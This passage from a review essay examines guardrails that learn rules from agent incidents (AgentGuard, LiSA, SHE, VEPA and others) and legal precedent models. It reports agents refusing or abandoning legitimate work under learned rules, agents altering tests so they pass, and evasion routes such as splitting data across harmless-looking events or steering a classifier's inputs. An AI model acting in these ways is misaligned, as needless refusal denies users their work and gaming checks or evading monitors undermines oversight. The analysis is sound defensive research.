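Every round used the same tasks, so the table mainly shows that an agent that once poured coffee over a television doesn't do it again when given the same instruction. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rules generalise beyond individual tasks, and there is some support for this, since nine rules were enough for 54 incidents. But AIR had already processed those incidents, and many of the coding tasks were close variants of one another. A better test would have been to write the rules from half the tasks and count incidents in the other half.

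A guardrail that blocked everything would also eliminate incidents, so the researchers ran harmless tasks too. For the simulated home, they chose 50 from the same collection that closely resembled dangerous ones, such as microwaving a potato instead of a fork. AIR flagged none of them. It also flagged none of 35 ordinary browser tasks, but the browser agent finished only eight of those, so many may never have reached a step that could cause a false alarm. These tests counted tasks that AIR mistook for incidents, so they measure its hand-written incident checks more than the learned rules. The researchers report no such test for the code agent, whose rule against copying system files is the most likely to block harmless work.

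### New tasks of the same kind

In *AgentGuard*, Wuyang Dai and Song Wang started with 642 recorded failures by coding agents on 382 tasks. They set 100 of the tasks aside before writing any rules, then condensed the 461 failures from the other 282 tasks into 15 rules.

Each rule has a condition, a forbidden action, any exceptions, a safe alternative and the stage of work at which it applies. One rule covers an agent fixing a bug exposed by a failing test. The agent must not change the test to make it pass, unless the task asks for a corrected test. It should repair the code and run the test again.

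Each task was a series of ordinary steps with one planted problem, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. Dai and Wang ran Claude Code with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on each held-out task, three times without the rules and three times with them.

| Outcome | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agent misbehaved at some point | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Agent handled the planted problem correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
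| Agent finished all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Agent needlessly refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Fully successful run | 21.7% | 35.0% |

This is much better evidence than AIR's, because none of the agent's rules had been written from the task it was doing. However, the agent now refused legitimate work in almost a fifth of runs. Often it correctly stopped at the planted problem but then gave up on other steps it could safely have finished. The fall in completed work from 49% to 42% could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a fall of 17 points. Even so, more runs succeeded overall. Reviewers judged that the rules had prevented a bad action in 129 of the 300 runs, and in 100 of those the agent lost no legitimate work.

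The new tasks were quite similar to the old ones. They came from the same collection, contained the same kinds of planted problems, and all ran on a single code repository. Ordinary users don't plant a problem in every task, so neither the benefit nor the drawback would carry over directly to normal work. The reviewers could also see which runs had the rules, and this may have influenced their judgments.

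Dai and Wang didn't compare their rules with rules written in advance, so their experiment can't settle whether drawing rules from failures works better. Several of the 15 rules are advice that a careful engineer might have given without seeing any failures, such as diagnosing an error before retrying or editing only the necessary files. A supporter of general rules could say that studying 461 failures was an inefficient way to rediscover good practice. A supporter of the case-by-case approach could answer that engineers can think of hundreds of sensible rules, and that the failures showed which ones this agent needed.

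*Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a similar test with two rounds of revision. The guardrail uses an allowlist, a list of what an agent may do. The researchers revised the list after looking at its errors, and scored each version on examples they had not used to write it. Accuracy rose from 91.9% to 96.1% after the first revision, but only to 96.7% after the second. The second revision may still have been worthwhile, because the final version wrongly approved 2.7% of requests, down from 5.1%.

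A rule can also fail because the agent ignores it. AgentGuard only adds text to the agent's instructions and can't block an action. The agent misbehaved at least once on 74 of the 100 held-out tasks without the rules and on 33 with them. The rules may have covered some of the remaining failures.

Software can enforce some rules exactly. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested guardrails written as code on requirements that a program can check. Without the guardrails, agents broke these requirements in 20% to 78% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. With them, the agents couldn't break the requirements and completed at least as much useful work. This is good evidence for writing rules in advance when a company knows what it wants to forbid and can express it in code. An incident can also reveal a requirement nobody had thought of, which a programmer can then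 enforce the same way.

### Storing cases or abstracting rules

A lesson that is too specific to one failure is of little use elsewhere. *BenchTrace* (2026) describes an agent that failed at a text adventure game and wrote itself a note listing particular rooms, directions and ways to die. The note didn't help once the situation changed. Xiao and colleagues had GPT-5 write AIR's incident checks and found that they could be too narrow or too broad. A check for "put metal fork in microwave" would miss other dangerous objects, while "microwave may cause a fire hazard" was too vague to identify the danger and caused more false alarms.

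*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of stored cases with abstract rules. Its guardrail is a small language model that allows or refuses each request and is never retrained. Users report some of its mistakes along with the correct answer. At the end of each day, the system turns these reports into written guidance for the guardrail.

A stronger model first reads the day's mistakes and writes up to three broad policies. One policy from the experiments lets people in confidential roles share general or public information, such as a conference schedule, as long as they disclose nothing protected.

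Broad policies tend to go wrong where similar cases deserve different answers. LiSA groups similar past cases, looks for groups that contain both permissions and refusals, and writes a pair of narrow local rules for each. One group concerned telling others that a man named Ben had attended a public lecture. The event was usually a lecture or an interfaith dialogue in the cases where this was acceptable, and tended to involve a fringe group with radical beliefs in the rest. The guardrail receives both rules, along with the facts that separate the cases, and decides which rule fits, a choice much like the one HYPO gave lawyers.

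Kim and colleagues give a formula for the most that local rules can help. If a broad policy covers a share *q* of all requests and is wrong for a share *m* of those, narrower local rules can correct at most *q* × *m* of all decisions. For example, if "refuse to send confidential files to outsiders" covers 10% of requests and is wrong for a fifth of them, local rules could correct at most 2% of all decisions.

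LiSA also holds back each broad policy until enough cases have confirmed it. Finally, it rebuilds its guidance from all the reports so far instead of adding each new policy to a list. A growing list would fill up with overlapping policies, and its contents would depend on the order in which the reports arrived.

To test the system, Kim and colleagues simulated a period of use with three benchmarks, two on privacy and one on harmful requests to agents. In the privacy tests, the guardrail handled 50 requests a day for ten days and learned only from its own mistakes. The researchers then scored it on 500 other requests. No scenario had variants in both sets, so the test scenarios were new, but of the same kind as those the guardrail had already handled.

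They compared LiSA with three simpler kinds of memory adapted from other systems. Synapse stores corrected cases and retrieves the most similar ones. Their version of ReasoningBank turns failures into broad policies but has no local rules or confidence threshold. The third, from *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025), is a list of safety checks that the guardrail revises as it goes.

The table gives each system's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed violations and needless refusals. In the last two columns, the researchers deliberately reversed some of the reported answers.

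| What the guardrail remembers | All reports correct | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Safety checklist (AGrail) | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Past cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad policies (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| Broad policies, local rules and a threshold (LiSA) | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

When the reports were correct, broad policies clearly beat stored cases. The two were almost level when a tenth of the reports were wrong, and stored cases were very slightly ahead when a fifth were wrong. A wrong report stored as a case causes errors only on similar requests, while a policy made from it causes errors on everything the policy covers. Horty's model has the same trade-off, because a short reason settles more requests and so causes more errors when it is mistaken.

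How abstract a rule should be therefore depends on how far a company can trust its rulings. If experienced reviewers have discussed each incident and agree, it makes sense to generalise boldly. A company that relies on users clicking a button to say "this was wrong" should stay closer to the individual cases, or wait for more of them before generalising.

LiSA did best in every column by combining local rules with a threshold. When the reports were correct, most of its advantage came from the local rules. Removing them lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931, while removing the threshold lowered it only to 0.959. The threshold mattered much more when a fifth of the reports were wrong. Without it, LiSA scored 0.854, slightly below plain stored cases.

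The skill of the policy writer also matters. When Kim and colleagues had a weaker model write the policies, the same one that ran the guardrail, LiSA's score with correct reports fell to 0.915, below ReasoningBank's score with a strong model writing its policies.

### How many confirmations a rule needs

LiSA's threshold takes account of how many cases support a policy, so a policy that has been right a hundred times earns more trust than one that has been right once, even though both have perfect records. For each broad policy, the system counts the cases that confirm it, *s*, and the cases that contradict it, *c*. It starts by treating every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Given the counts, the probability distribution for the policy's reliability is Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*). The policy's confidence score is the 5th percentile of this distribution, so there is a 95% chance that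 its true reliability is higher.

If nothing has contradicted the policy, the score is simply 0.05^(1/(*s* + 1)).

| Confirmations, with no contradictions | Confidence score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 58 | 0.95 |

Kim and colleagues set the threshold at 0.55, so four confirmations fall just short and five are enough. A policy needs seven confirmations if it has one contradiction, and about fifteen if it has five. They also tried a threshold based only on the share of cases the policy got right. When a fifth of the reports were wrong, this version scored 0.883, compared with 0.917 for the one that also accounted for the number of cases.

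A threshold of 0.55 is low for anything important. Kim and colleagues prove that a passing policy has an expected error rate of at most (1 − 0.55) + 0.05, or 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. Most policies will do better than this. After five confirmations and no contradictions, for example, the expected error rate is one in seven. A company could require a score of 0.95, but a policy would then need 58 confirmations in a row.

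Waiting for confirmations makes sense for common requests where mistakes do little harm. But nobody should wait for five deleted backups, let alone 58, before forbidding an agent to delete the only copy of something. LiSA allows different thresholds for policies that refuse and policies that permit, so a company could let a refusal take effect after a single report and require much more evidence before relaxing a restriction. Kim and colleagues didn't show how well this works, because most policies in their simulations soon had high scores and changing the thresholds made little difference.

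The formula also assumes that each confirmation is separate evidence for the policy, but LiSA's counts don't always satisfy this. A new policy starts with one confirmation for every report that day with the same correct answer, whatever the report was about. If six users report wrong refusals on the same day and nobody reports a wrong permission, a new policy on sharing conference schedules starts with six confirmations. It passes the threshold immediately, even if five of the reports had nothing to do with conferences. Later feedback can lower its score, but the guardrail may already have relied on it by then.

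Real mistakes in reporting are also unlikely to be random. Suppose everyone in a sales department finds the approval process annoying and reports each refusal as an error. A policy that permits their transfers will quickly collect confirmations, and the threshold offers no protection because the reports all agree. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be delayed, related to one another or wrong in a systematic way, and that their simulations don't capture this. (Which incidents people report in the first place is a further problem.)

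### Tasks of an unfamiliar kind

Luo and colleagues tested whether a checklist that the AGrail guardrail developed on some types of website would help on others. The guardrail uses two copies of a language model. One proposes safety checks for an action, drawing on checks stored for similar actions, and the other carries them out and deletes any that seem wrong or redundant. The researchers froze the checklist after training. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score on the new types of website rose from 89.7 without a checklist to 93.9 with one. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, it rose only from 65.9 to 68.0, though it reached 77.8 when the guardrail could keep revising the checklist during the test.

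This shows that stored checks can transfer, but it is weak evidence for learning from decided incidents, because the models revised the checklist using their own judgment, without anyone ruling on the cases. In the main experiments, the researchers also supplied the benchmark's safety requirements, so AGrail mostly worked out how to apply rules it already had. Its results could also depend on the order of the cases. When Luo and colleagues shuffled them, accuracy with GPT-4o-mini varied by about eight points around an average of 73%, while accuracy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied much less.

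*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learned from only 15 tasks, each run under normal conditions and under five kinds of attack. The system revises an agent's safety instructions, rules and tool restrictions, along with a memory of persistent failures. Each memory entry describes a forbidden behaviour and a similar one that is still allowed, with examples of both. The system keeps a revision only if safety improves and the agent does at least as much useful work as before. It accepted revisions in only five of 20 rounds, so a company that added every proposed rule without testing it would probably make its guardrail worse.

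On 185 other tasks from the same benchmark, the revisions cut the share of successful attacks from 8.6% to 5.5% and raised the agent's task completion under attack from 33.5% to 47.6%. AgentGuard's rules had made its agent refuse legitimate work, so it is encouraging that learned rules can improve both safety and usefulness. The paired records may be part of the reason. When Qu and colleagues reset the memory to its single starting entry, task completion under attack fell to 40.7%, a larger drop than resetting any other part of the system caused. But the reset removed the lessons along with the pairing, so it doesn't show that the pairing itself helped.

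The revised system also did better on AgentHarm, a separate benchmark of requests to misuse an agent, where its harm score fell from 19.8% to 9.8%. This result is more convincing than the first because a different model judged it. On the original benchmark, GPT-5.5 both wrote the revisions and judged the results, so the revisions might partly have suited its own standards.

A rule can generalise well even if many people would reject the ruling it came from. In one of the 15 tasks, a user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app on their phone. The benchmark treats installing it as unsafe, and the system learned to recommend apps and point to the official store but never to install anything. This rule is clear and reusable, but it forbids what the user asked for.

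*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a harder and more realistic setup. Tasks arrived one at a time, and the system could learn only from finished tasks. After 512 tasks, the researchers froze the written rules and tested them on 300 other tasks.

| Held-out tasks | Rules | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 attacks in new settings | Starting rules | 20% | 2% |
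| 200 attacks in new settings | Learned rules | 0% | 86.5% |
| 100 ordinary safety tasks | Starting rules | 17% | 73% |
| 100 ordinary safety tasks | Learned rules | 23% | 67% |

On the attacks, the learned rules were better in every way, and the starting rules had been so cautious that the agent finished almost nothing. On ordinary safety tasks, the learned rules did slightly worse, by six tasks in a hundred. That difference could be chance, but there is no sign of improvement. This is surprising because the attacks took place in settings the system had never seen, while the ordinary tasks were a random sample from a benchmark it had been learning from. Perhaps the attacks used similar tricks in every setting, so that one rule covered many of them, while the ordinary failures had less in common. If so, a rule will prevent a new failure when the cause is the same, even if the circumstances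 look different.

Cheng and colleagues also tested SHE under their conditions, updating it after every task. On the held-out tasks, 29% of outcomes were unsafe, about the same as with SafeHarness, a fixed set of protections that SHE had easily outperformed in its own paper. SHE may depend on being able to repeat tasks and reject bad revisions. A company could do the same by replaying old incidents in a test environment before it changes a rule.

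### Evidence from real work

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) is the closest thing to a deployment log. The researchers followed coding agents working on more than 35 production services and turned human reviewers' corrections into permanent written rules. The number of rules grew from 5 to 18 over 11 recorded sessions. The researchers tracked nine classes of error and found no repeats on the 74 later occasions when a session could have repeated one.

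That is an average of about eight occasions per class of error. By LiSA's formula, eight confirmations without a contradiction give a confidence score of 0.72, which would pass its threshold but is far from certainty. Aggarwal and Ghalaty had no comparison group without the rules, so some of the errors might not have come back even without them.

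## Whether the rules stay consistent as decisions accumulate

Each rule a company adds after an incident is another that a later decision can contradict. The two rulings so far in the file-sending example are consistent. One reviewer refused to send a confidential file (C) to an outsider (X) who had signed an agreement (D), because the file was confidential. Another permitted the same transfer because a manager had approved it (A).

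Suppose a panel that has never seen ruling 2 is deciding whether an outsider who has signed nothing can receive a confidential file, again with a manager's approval.

**Ruling 3.** Factors: C, X, A. Outcome: refuse. Reason: C.

Ruling 2 ranked approval above confidentiality, but ruling 3 ranked them in the opposite order. Software that compared each new ruling with the old ones would have caught the contradiction. The rules can still contain contradictions if two departments merge separate logs, or if the rulings are older than the software.

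The basic form of the reason model then allows no decision on any request, because it allows a decision only if adding it leaves the record consistent, and this record will be inconsistent whatever anyone adds. A dispute about managers' approval would therefore leave the guardrail unable to send or refuse a press release.

### Working with a contradictory record

Horty suggested a repair, and Canavotto works it out in detail in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*. A reviewer may make any decision that adds no new conflict to those already on record. If the record is consistent, this rule gives the same answers as the basic model.

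To apply the test, a reviewer looks for two kinds of past ruling. A defeater is a ruling for the opposite outcome, in a case where a reason also present in the new request outweighed the proposed reason. A supporter is a ruling for the same outcome that relied on all or part of the proposed reason, even though every opposing factor in the new request was present in that case too. A proposed decision is forbidden only if it has a defeater and no supporter.

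If a manager has approved a confidential file for a colleague, the factors are C (confidentiality) and A (approval). A decision to permit this because of the approval has ruling 2 as a supporter and ruling 3 as a defeater. The roles are reversed for a decision to refuse because of confidentiality. The reviewer may make either decision.

| Factors in the new request | After rulings 1 and 2 | After ruling 3 |
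|---|---|---|
| C, X, D | Refuse | Refuse |
| C, X, D, A | Permit | Permit |
| X, A | Permit | Permit |
| C, A | Permit | Open |
| C, X, A | Permit | Open |
| C, M, A | Open | Refuse |

Rulings 1 and 2 settled twelve of the sixteen combinations of the original four factors, and ruling 3 unsettles only two of them. For example, the guardrail must still permit a transfer that has both an approval and a signed agreement, because ruling 3 involved no agreement and so can't support refusing one that has it.

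The last row is more surprising. Reviewers could previously decide either way on transferring approved confidential data about a child (M). Ruling 3 is now a defeater for permitting the transfer, and ruling 2 can't support permitting it because that case didn't involve a child. The contradictory ruling has therefore created a duty to refuse. Canavotto explains that two conflicting precedents can cover different cases, so a new case may fall under only one of them.

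The guardrail can never have contradictory duties, because permitting a request and refusing it can't both be forbidden. Suppose a past permission rules out refusing a request, even if the reviewer relies on every factor in favour of refusal. Then the earlier reviewer must have permitted a transfer despite all those factors, for a reason that is present again now. The earlier ruling therefore supports permitting the new request, so permission is allowed.

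The test also takes little computation. With 300 refusals and 200 permissions on record, software can check a proposed permission in at most 700 comparisons, however many factors the company uses.

When either decision would contradict a precedent and both are allowed, Canavotto suggests preferring the one with fewer defeaters, as long as it has at least as many supporters. For the colleague's file, each side has one supporter and one defeater, so the count doesn't settle the matter. If a fourth reviewer repeated ruling 2, the count would favor permission. Until then, two reviewers can follow the model and still give opposite answers to identical requests. The repair stops a contradiction from spreading to unrelated requests, but a person still has to decide which ruling to set aside.

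### Weighing precedents by their track record

Counting precedents gives every ruling the same weight, even one that later reviewers have mostly ignored. Morello and Ciabattoni, in *A Bayesian View of the Result Model*, propose estimating how reliable each precedent is.

They expect contradictions in any real record. People have different values, and some cases are so finely balanced that one person might decide them differently on different days. The factors may also be too coarse. Their example comes from DIAS, a collection of American court opinions on drug-related traffic stops that Gray and colleagues coded. One factor is that the vehicle's contents suggest drugs. Some courts found this alone enough to detain a driver, while others found it insufficient even alongside other grounds for suspicion. The factor tended to mean a strong smell of marijuana or visible white powder in the first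 group of cases, and a faint odour or some syringes in the second.

The model builds on the result model, so it needs only the factors and outcome of each case. For each precedent, software finds the other cases it should have settled and counts how many came out the same way and how many didn't. As with LiSA's policies, these counts give a probability distribution for the precedent's reliability. When a new case arrives, the software draws a reliability for each applicable precedent from its distribution. The precedent votes for its own outcome with that probability and otherwise abstains. The software repeats the vote many times, predicts the outcome that wins most often, and reports that outcome's share of the votes as its confidence.

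Many weak precedents can still outvote a strong one. Suppose one refusal applies to a request, and reviewers followed it in 18 of the 20 cases it covered. Three permissions also apply, but reviewers followed each in only two of the five cases it covered. On average, the refusal contributes 0.86 votes and the permissions together contribute 1.29, so permission is more likely to win.

In *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray fix this by combining odds instead of votes. Reviewers followed the refusal nine times for every time they didn't, which gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of refusing. They followed each permission less than half the time, so each one is evidence for refusal, at odds of 3 to 2. If the two outcomes are equally common overall and the precedents are independent, multiplying the odds gives about 30 to 1 for refusal. The full method, LOPA,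 also allows for the uncertainty in each rate. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, it drops a precedent when a closer one for the same side already covers the case.

The researchers tested LOPA and three simpler methods on 201 DIAS cases. They trained each method on 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 30 random splits. The strict method answers only when every applicable precedent agrees. For comparison, they included a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The F1 scores are averages over the two outcomes.

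| Method | Cases answered | F1 on those cases | F1 if blanks count as "detention justified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict agreement | 68.7% | 0.841 | 0.733 |
| Majority of precedents | 82.9% | 0.786 | 0.751 |
| Votes weighted by reliability | 85.9% | 0.780 | 0.750 |
| LOPA | 85.9% | 0.783 | 0.754 |
| Random forest | 100% | 0.740 | 0.740 |

With about 40 cases in each test, the differences in the last column are too small to show that any method is better. LOPA's practical advantage is its shorter explanations. It relied on an average of 2.5 precedents per decision, compared with 6.1 for the weighted vote.

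The second column also gives a rough measure of how often judges' decisions conflict. The weighted vote can answer whenever any precedent applies, but the strict method can answer only when the precedents agree. The difference between them is the share of test cases with precedents on both sides, about 17%, or a fifth of the cases with any precedent. A guardrail that sent such requests to a human would create a lot of work, though an agent's everyday requests are probably less contentious than disputes that reach a court.

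Disagreement among precedents was an imperfect guide to which cases were risky. LOPA's confidence was low in many cases where all the precedents agreed and high in several where they didn't. A company might therefore do better to send a request to a human when only unreliable rulings cover it, even if no precedent contradicts those rulings.

A precedent's track record shows how often people followed it, not whether it was right. If tired reviewers start approving everything, the old refusals will look unreliable and the model will learn to discount them. DIAS also contains no dates, so the test couldn't show whether precedents become less reliable over time.

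### How consistent real decisions are

In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2024), van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues examined how often records break the rules of precedent. They translated whole datasets into logical formulas and looked for contradictions using Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once.

They used a version of the result model that allows scales as well as simple factors. A case is inconsistent if it is at least as strong for the opposite outcome as another case that received that outcome. In one of their examples, people are judged to be at high or low risk of committing another crime, and being younger and having more previous offences both count towards high risk. If a 40-year-old with three previous offences is judged high risk and a 35-year-old with five is judged low risk, both cases are inconsistent. The consistency score is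 the percentage of cases without such a conflict.

| Dataset | Cases | Source of the outcomes | Consistent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS data on reoffending | 5,873 | What people later did | 8.1% |
| The same, using only age and previous offences | 1,342 | What people later did | 4.2% |
| The same two features with new outcomes | 907 | A simple rule | 100% |
| Dutch law on compensation for harm | 1,024 | A legal rule | 98.6% |
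| A fictional welfare benefit | 99,988 | An eligibility rule | 48.5% or 71.1% |

COMPAS is software that American courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The 8.1% is less alarming than it looks because those outcomes record whether people reoffended within two years. Nobody decided them, so they set no precedent for other cases. When the researchers replaced the outcomes with the predictions of a simple rule based on age and previous offences, every case was consistent.

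A few unusual cases can also lower the score sharply. One woman of 49 with no previous offences reoffended, and one man of 23 with eleven previous offences didn't. Together they account for conflicts in roughly 4,000 of the 5,873 cases. A company with a low score should therefore check for a handful of odd rulings before concluding that its reviewers decide at random.

The welfare data show that a record can fail the test even when one fixed rule produced every outcome. The benefit helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be nearby if the spouse is an inpatient and far away if the spouse is an outpatient. The model requires each feature to favor the same outcome in every case, and distance does not. The two scores differ because they come from two statistical methods for estimating which outcome each feature favors, and the methods gave opposite results for distance.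 When van Woerkom and colleagues removed distance, patient type and sex, and simplified the rule to match, consistency rose to 100%.

A guardrail could have the same problem with encryption, which can count for or against sending a file. If a company lists encryption only as a factor in favor of sending, sensible rulings will look contradictory.

In a doctoral thesis with the same main title, van Woerkom (2025) examined the scores COMPAS itself produced. The developer has described them as the output of regression models, which broadly means the software adds up weighted inputs. Van Woerkom proved that any such model produces fully consistent decisions, yet the consistency of the raw risk scores was 0%. The most likely explanation is that the public data lack some of the inputs, such as information about drug problems.

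COMPAS also recommends how closely to supervise each person, based mainly on its risk scores. These recommendations were 81% consistent with the raw risk scores and 100% consistent with the same scores on a ten-point scale. That should have been impossible, because grouping the inputs more coarsely can create conflicts but can't remove them. Van Woerkom found that the software had converted the raw scores using several comparison groups, some almost entirely male. The dataset didn't record this step, which caused the apparent contradictions.

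A company should therefore check whether its reviewers knew something that isn't in the log before blaming them for conflicting rulings. If the panel that made ruling 3 had learned that the manager approved the file without opening it, adding a factor for that would remove the conflict with ruling 2.

### VEPA: rules that software can check

All these methods deal with contradictions after they have entered the record. In *VEPA* (October 2026), Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on LiSA, describe a guardrail that keeps contradictions out. LiSA writes its guidance in ordinary language for a model to interpret, so nobody can be sure whether two pieces of guidance conflict until a case arises. VEPA's rules are executable, so software can compare them in advance.

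VEPA first turns each action into a typed event, a form with eight fields: who is acting, what they are doing, the data, the recipient, the purpose, the authorisation, the context and the tool. Each field accepts only values from a fixed list, such as "public" or "confidential" for the data. A language model fills in the form, entering "unknown" where evidence is missing.

A rule consists of conditions on these fields and a decision. For example, one rule refuses any event in which the data are confidential and the recipient is external. If no rule applies, VEPA makes no decision, and something else, such as a language model, has to decide.

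Even in this simple format, a rule that permits sending a file when the recipient is "not external" would also cover an unknown recipient, because "unknown" is not "external". The rule's writer has to exclude unknown values explicitly.

Two rules conflict if they give opposite decisions and some possible event would satisfy both, even if that event has never occurred. This test is stricter than the reason model's. In VEPA, "refuse if confidential" and "permit if approved" conflict because a file could be both confidential and approved. On the reason model, rulings 1 and 2 are compatible. In VEPA, the first rule would have to include the exception and become "refuse if confidential and not approved". Defenders of the strict rule model want judges to write exceptions into rules in the same way.

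VEPA is also more lenient because it learns only from events and correct answers, not from reviewers' reasons. Rulings 2 and 3 gave opposite answers about approved confidential files, but the recipient had signed an agreement in only one of them. VEPA could fit both by permitting approved files when there is an agreement and refusing approved confidential files when there isn't. Those rules are consistent, but they depend on a distinction that neither panel used.

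VEPA defines a regression as an event that the old rules decided correctly and the new rules decide wrongly or not at all. Even an update that only deletes a rule can therefore cause regressions.

### Repairing failures without breaking old decisions

After each round of use, VEPA takes the events for which it has received correct answers and separates those its rules got right from those they got wrong or left undecided. A language model then proposes a patch, which can add, delete or rewrite a rule, split a broad rule into narrower ones, or merge overlapping rules. VEPA tries up to 30 patches per update.

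A verifier, a program with no language model in it, checks each resulting set of rules and rejects any set that contains a conflict or a rule the software can't run. If two rules conflict, the verifier reports which ones to the language model before the model proposes another patch.

VEPA scores each passing set on how well it repairs the failures and how well it preserves the correct decisions. It discards a set only if another does at least as well on both scores and better on one. Each new patch starts from one of the remaining sets, with a preference for those that behave unlike the rest, so that the search doesn't keep refining near-copies of one idea.

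At the end, VEPA selects the set whose lower score, for repair or preservation, is highest. If one set scores 0.80 for repair and 0.85 for preservation, and another scores 0.70 and 1.00, VEPA selects the first, even though it breaks some old decisions and the second breaks none. The verifier forbids conflicts, but VEPA allows regressions if a set makes enough repairs. That may be reasonable for rules on sharing conference schedules, but a company wouldn't want to lose its ban on deleting the only backup this way. The company could prevent this by adding a list of past decisions that no update may change.

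A rule that passes still has no effect until enough cases support it. VEPA looks up every past event the rule covers and counts how many correct answers agree with it. It estimates the rule's error rate from these counts and activates the rule once the median estimate is 5% or less.

| Cases that contradict the rule | Supporting cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 |
| 1 | about 32 |
| 2 | about 51 |

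VEPA sets a higher bar than LiSA, which requires only five confirmations, but the bar is still fairly low. Because VEPA uses the median, a rule that barely passes has about an even chance of a true error rate above 5%.

The count is more trustworthy than LiSA's, since the software runs the rule on each stored event and ignores unrelated reports. But the supporting cases can include those the language model looked at when it wrote the rule. If thirteen similar failures prompted a rule, the same thirteen can activate it straight away, before it has been tested on a new one. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a stricter system could count only later cases, though this would mean waiting longer.

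### Results over many rounds

Nguyen and colleagues' main test combined three benchmarks of recorded agent behaviour, with 3,293 examples covering dangers such as leaked data, unauthorised access and instructions hidden in a tool's output. In each round, every system judged a batch of new events and then received the correct answers for half of them. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random orderings. The scores are F1, averaged over permissions and refusals.

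| Rounds | VEPA | LiSA | AGrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The ten-round scores count only the events that VEPA's active rules covered. All the systems faced the same events, but this selection may have left out the hardest ones. When the researchers tested the benchmarks separately, VEPA's rules covered between 80% and 89% of new events by the last round. They also ran a version in which a language model decided the events the rules didn't cover. That version also had the best score on the full stream, so VEPA's lead is less likely to come only from leaving out difficult events.

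None of the three systems got noticeably worse in the longer runs, so there is no sign here that accumulating rules eventually undermines a guardrail. But thirty rounds is short compared with how long a company would use its rules. Because the events were shuffled, later rounds also probably had much the same mix of dangers as earlier ones. The results after thirty rounds varied a good deal between orderings, and VEPA's standard deviation of 0.07 is larger than its lead over LiSA.

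The regression results measure drift more directly. Nguyen and colleagues took events that every system had judged correctly before learning anything and checked how many each got wrong after its updates. VEPA got 3.8% wrong, AGrail 7.5% and LiSA 8.5%. RIPPER, an older program that also writes explicit rules but relearns them from all the examples after every round, did worst at 12.7%. Making rules executable evidently isn't enough to protect old decisions. VEPA probably did better because it checks each update against those decisions.

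The researchers also removed parts of VEPA to see how much each contributed. This test covered every event and counted those the rules left undecided as errors.

| Part removed | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|
| Verifier | 0.13 |
| Search among several sets of rules | 0.04 |
| Evidence requirement | 0.03 |

The verifier clearly matters most. Without it, a language model's patches went straight into the rules, and even a capable model apparently writes rules that clash with its earlier ones. Some of the drop in score may have come from rules that the software couldn't run, which the verifier also screens out. The evidence requirement may raise the score by more than 0.03 when reports are unreliable. With a tenth of the reports wrong, VEPA scored 0.81, ahead of AGrail at 0.77 and LiSA at 0.76, but the researchers didn't report a score for that test without the requirement.

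### Misread events and shared mistakes

VEPA guarantees the same decision whenever the completed form and the active rules are the same, but a language model fills in the form and can misread the event. If the model misjudged the user's consent, as Claude Code's classifier sometimes did, it would put the wrong value in the authorisation field. The rules would then permit the action, and the verifier would find no conflict. An attacker who can influence the text that the model reads may be able to cause such errors on purpose. Nguyen and colleagues suggest filling in more of the fields directly from the software that runs the agent, because that software can identify with certainty which tool was called.

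The form also limits what VEPA can learn. If it has no field for whether a recipient has signed an agreement, no number of incidents will produce a rule about agreements. Two events that differ only in whether the recipient signed will have identical records, and if reviewers decide them differently, each decision will count as evidence against any rule that fits the other. Someone has to notice the problem and add a field. VEPA's rules also apply to one event at a time, so they would be likely to miss an agent that sends a customer list in twenty harmless-looking pieces.

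Finally, rules can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. VEPA allows for occasional contradictions but otherwise treats the reported answers as correct, so a sales department that reports every refusal as an error could lead it to adopt wrong rules, as could happen with LiSA. Thirteen such reports would be enough to activate a rule permitting the transfers, and the verifier would accept that rule as long as it didn't overlap with an existing refusal rule.

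## Whether language models can tell a precedent from a look-alike

VEPA uses a program to compare its rules, but many guardrails give a language model past cases or lessons and let it work out how they apply to a new request. Even a sound case base is then of little use if the model misses the fact that determined the outcome of the old case.

For example, a guardrail may have just sent a file under ruling 2, which relied on a manager's approval. If the next request looks similar but nobody has approved it, a language model may send the requested file too.

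### A correct decision followed by a wrong one

In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models for this mistake. Each model acted as an agent on a user's device, handling requests from a larger model in the cloud. The agent could carry out a request, skip it or ask the user.

The researchers built pairs of ten-item queues that differed only in the third item. In the file-deletion task, this item was an ordinary file in one queue and, in the other, a file that the legal department had released from a legal hold (an order to preserve it), so the agent was right to delete it. The seventh item in both queues was a file still on hold, so deleting it was a violation. Other queues used refunds that needed a manager's approval and software packages that were still in use.

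The safe rate is the share of runs without a violation. It fell in all 13 models, though by very different amounts.

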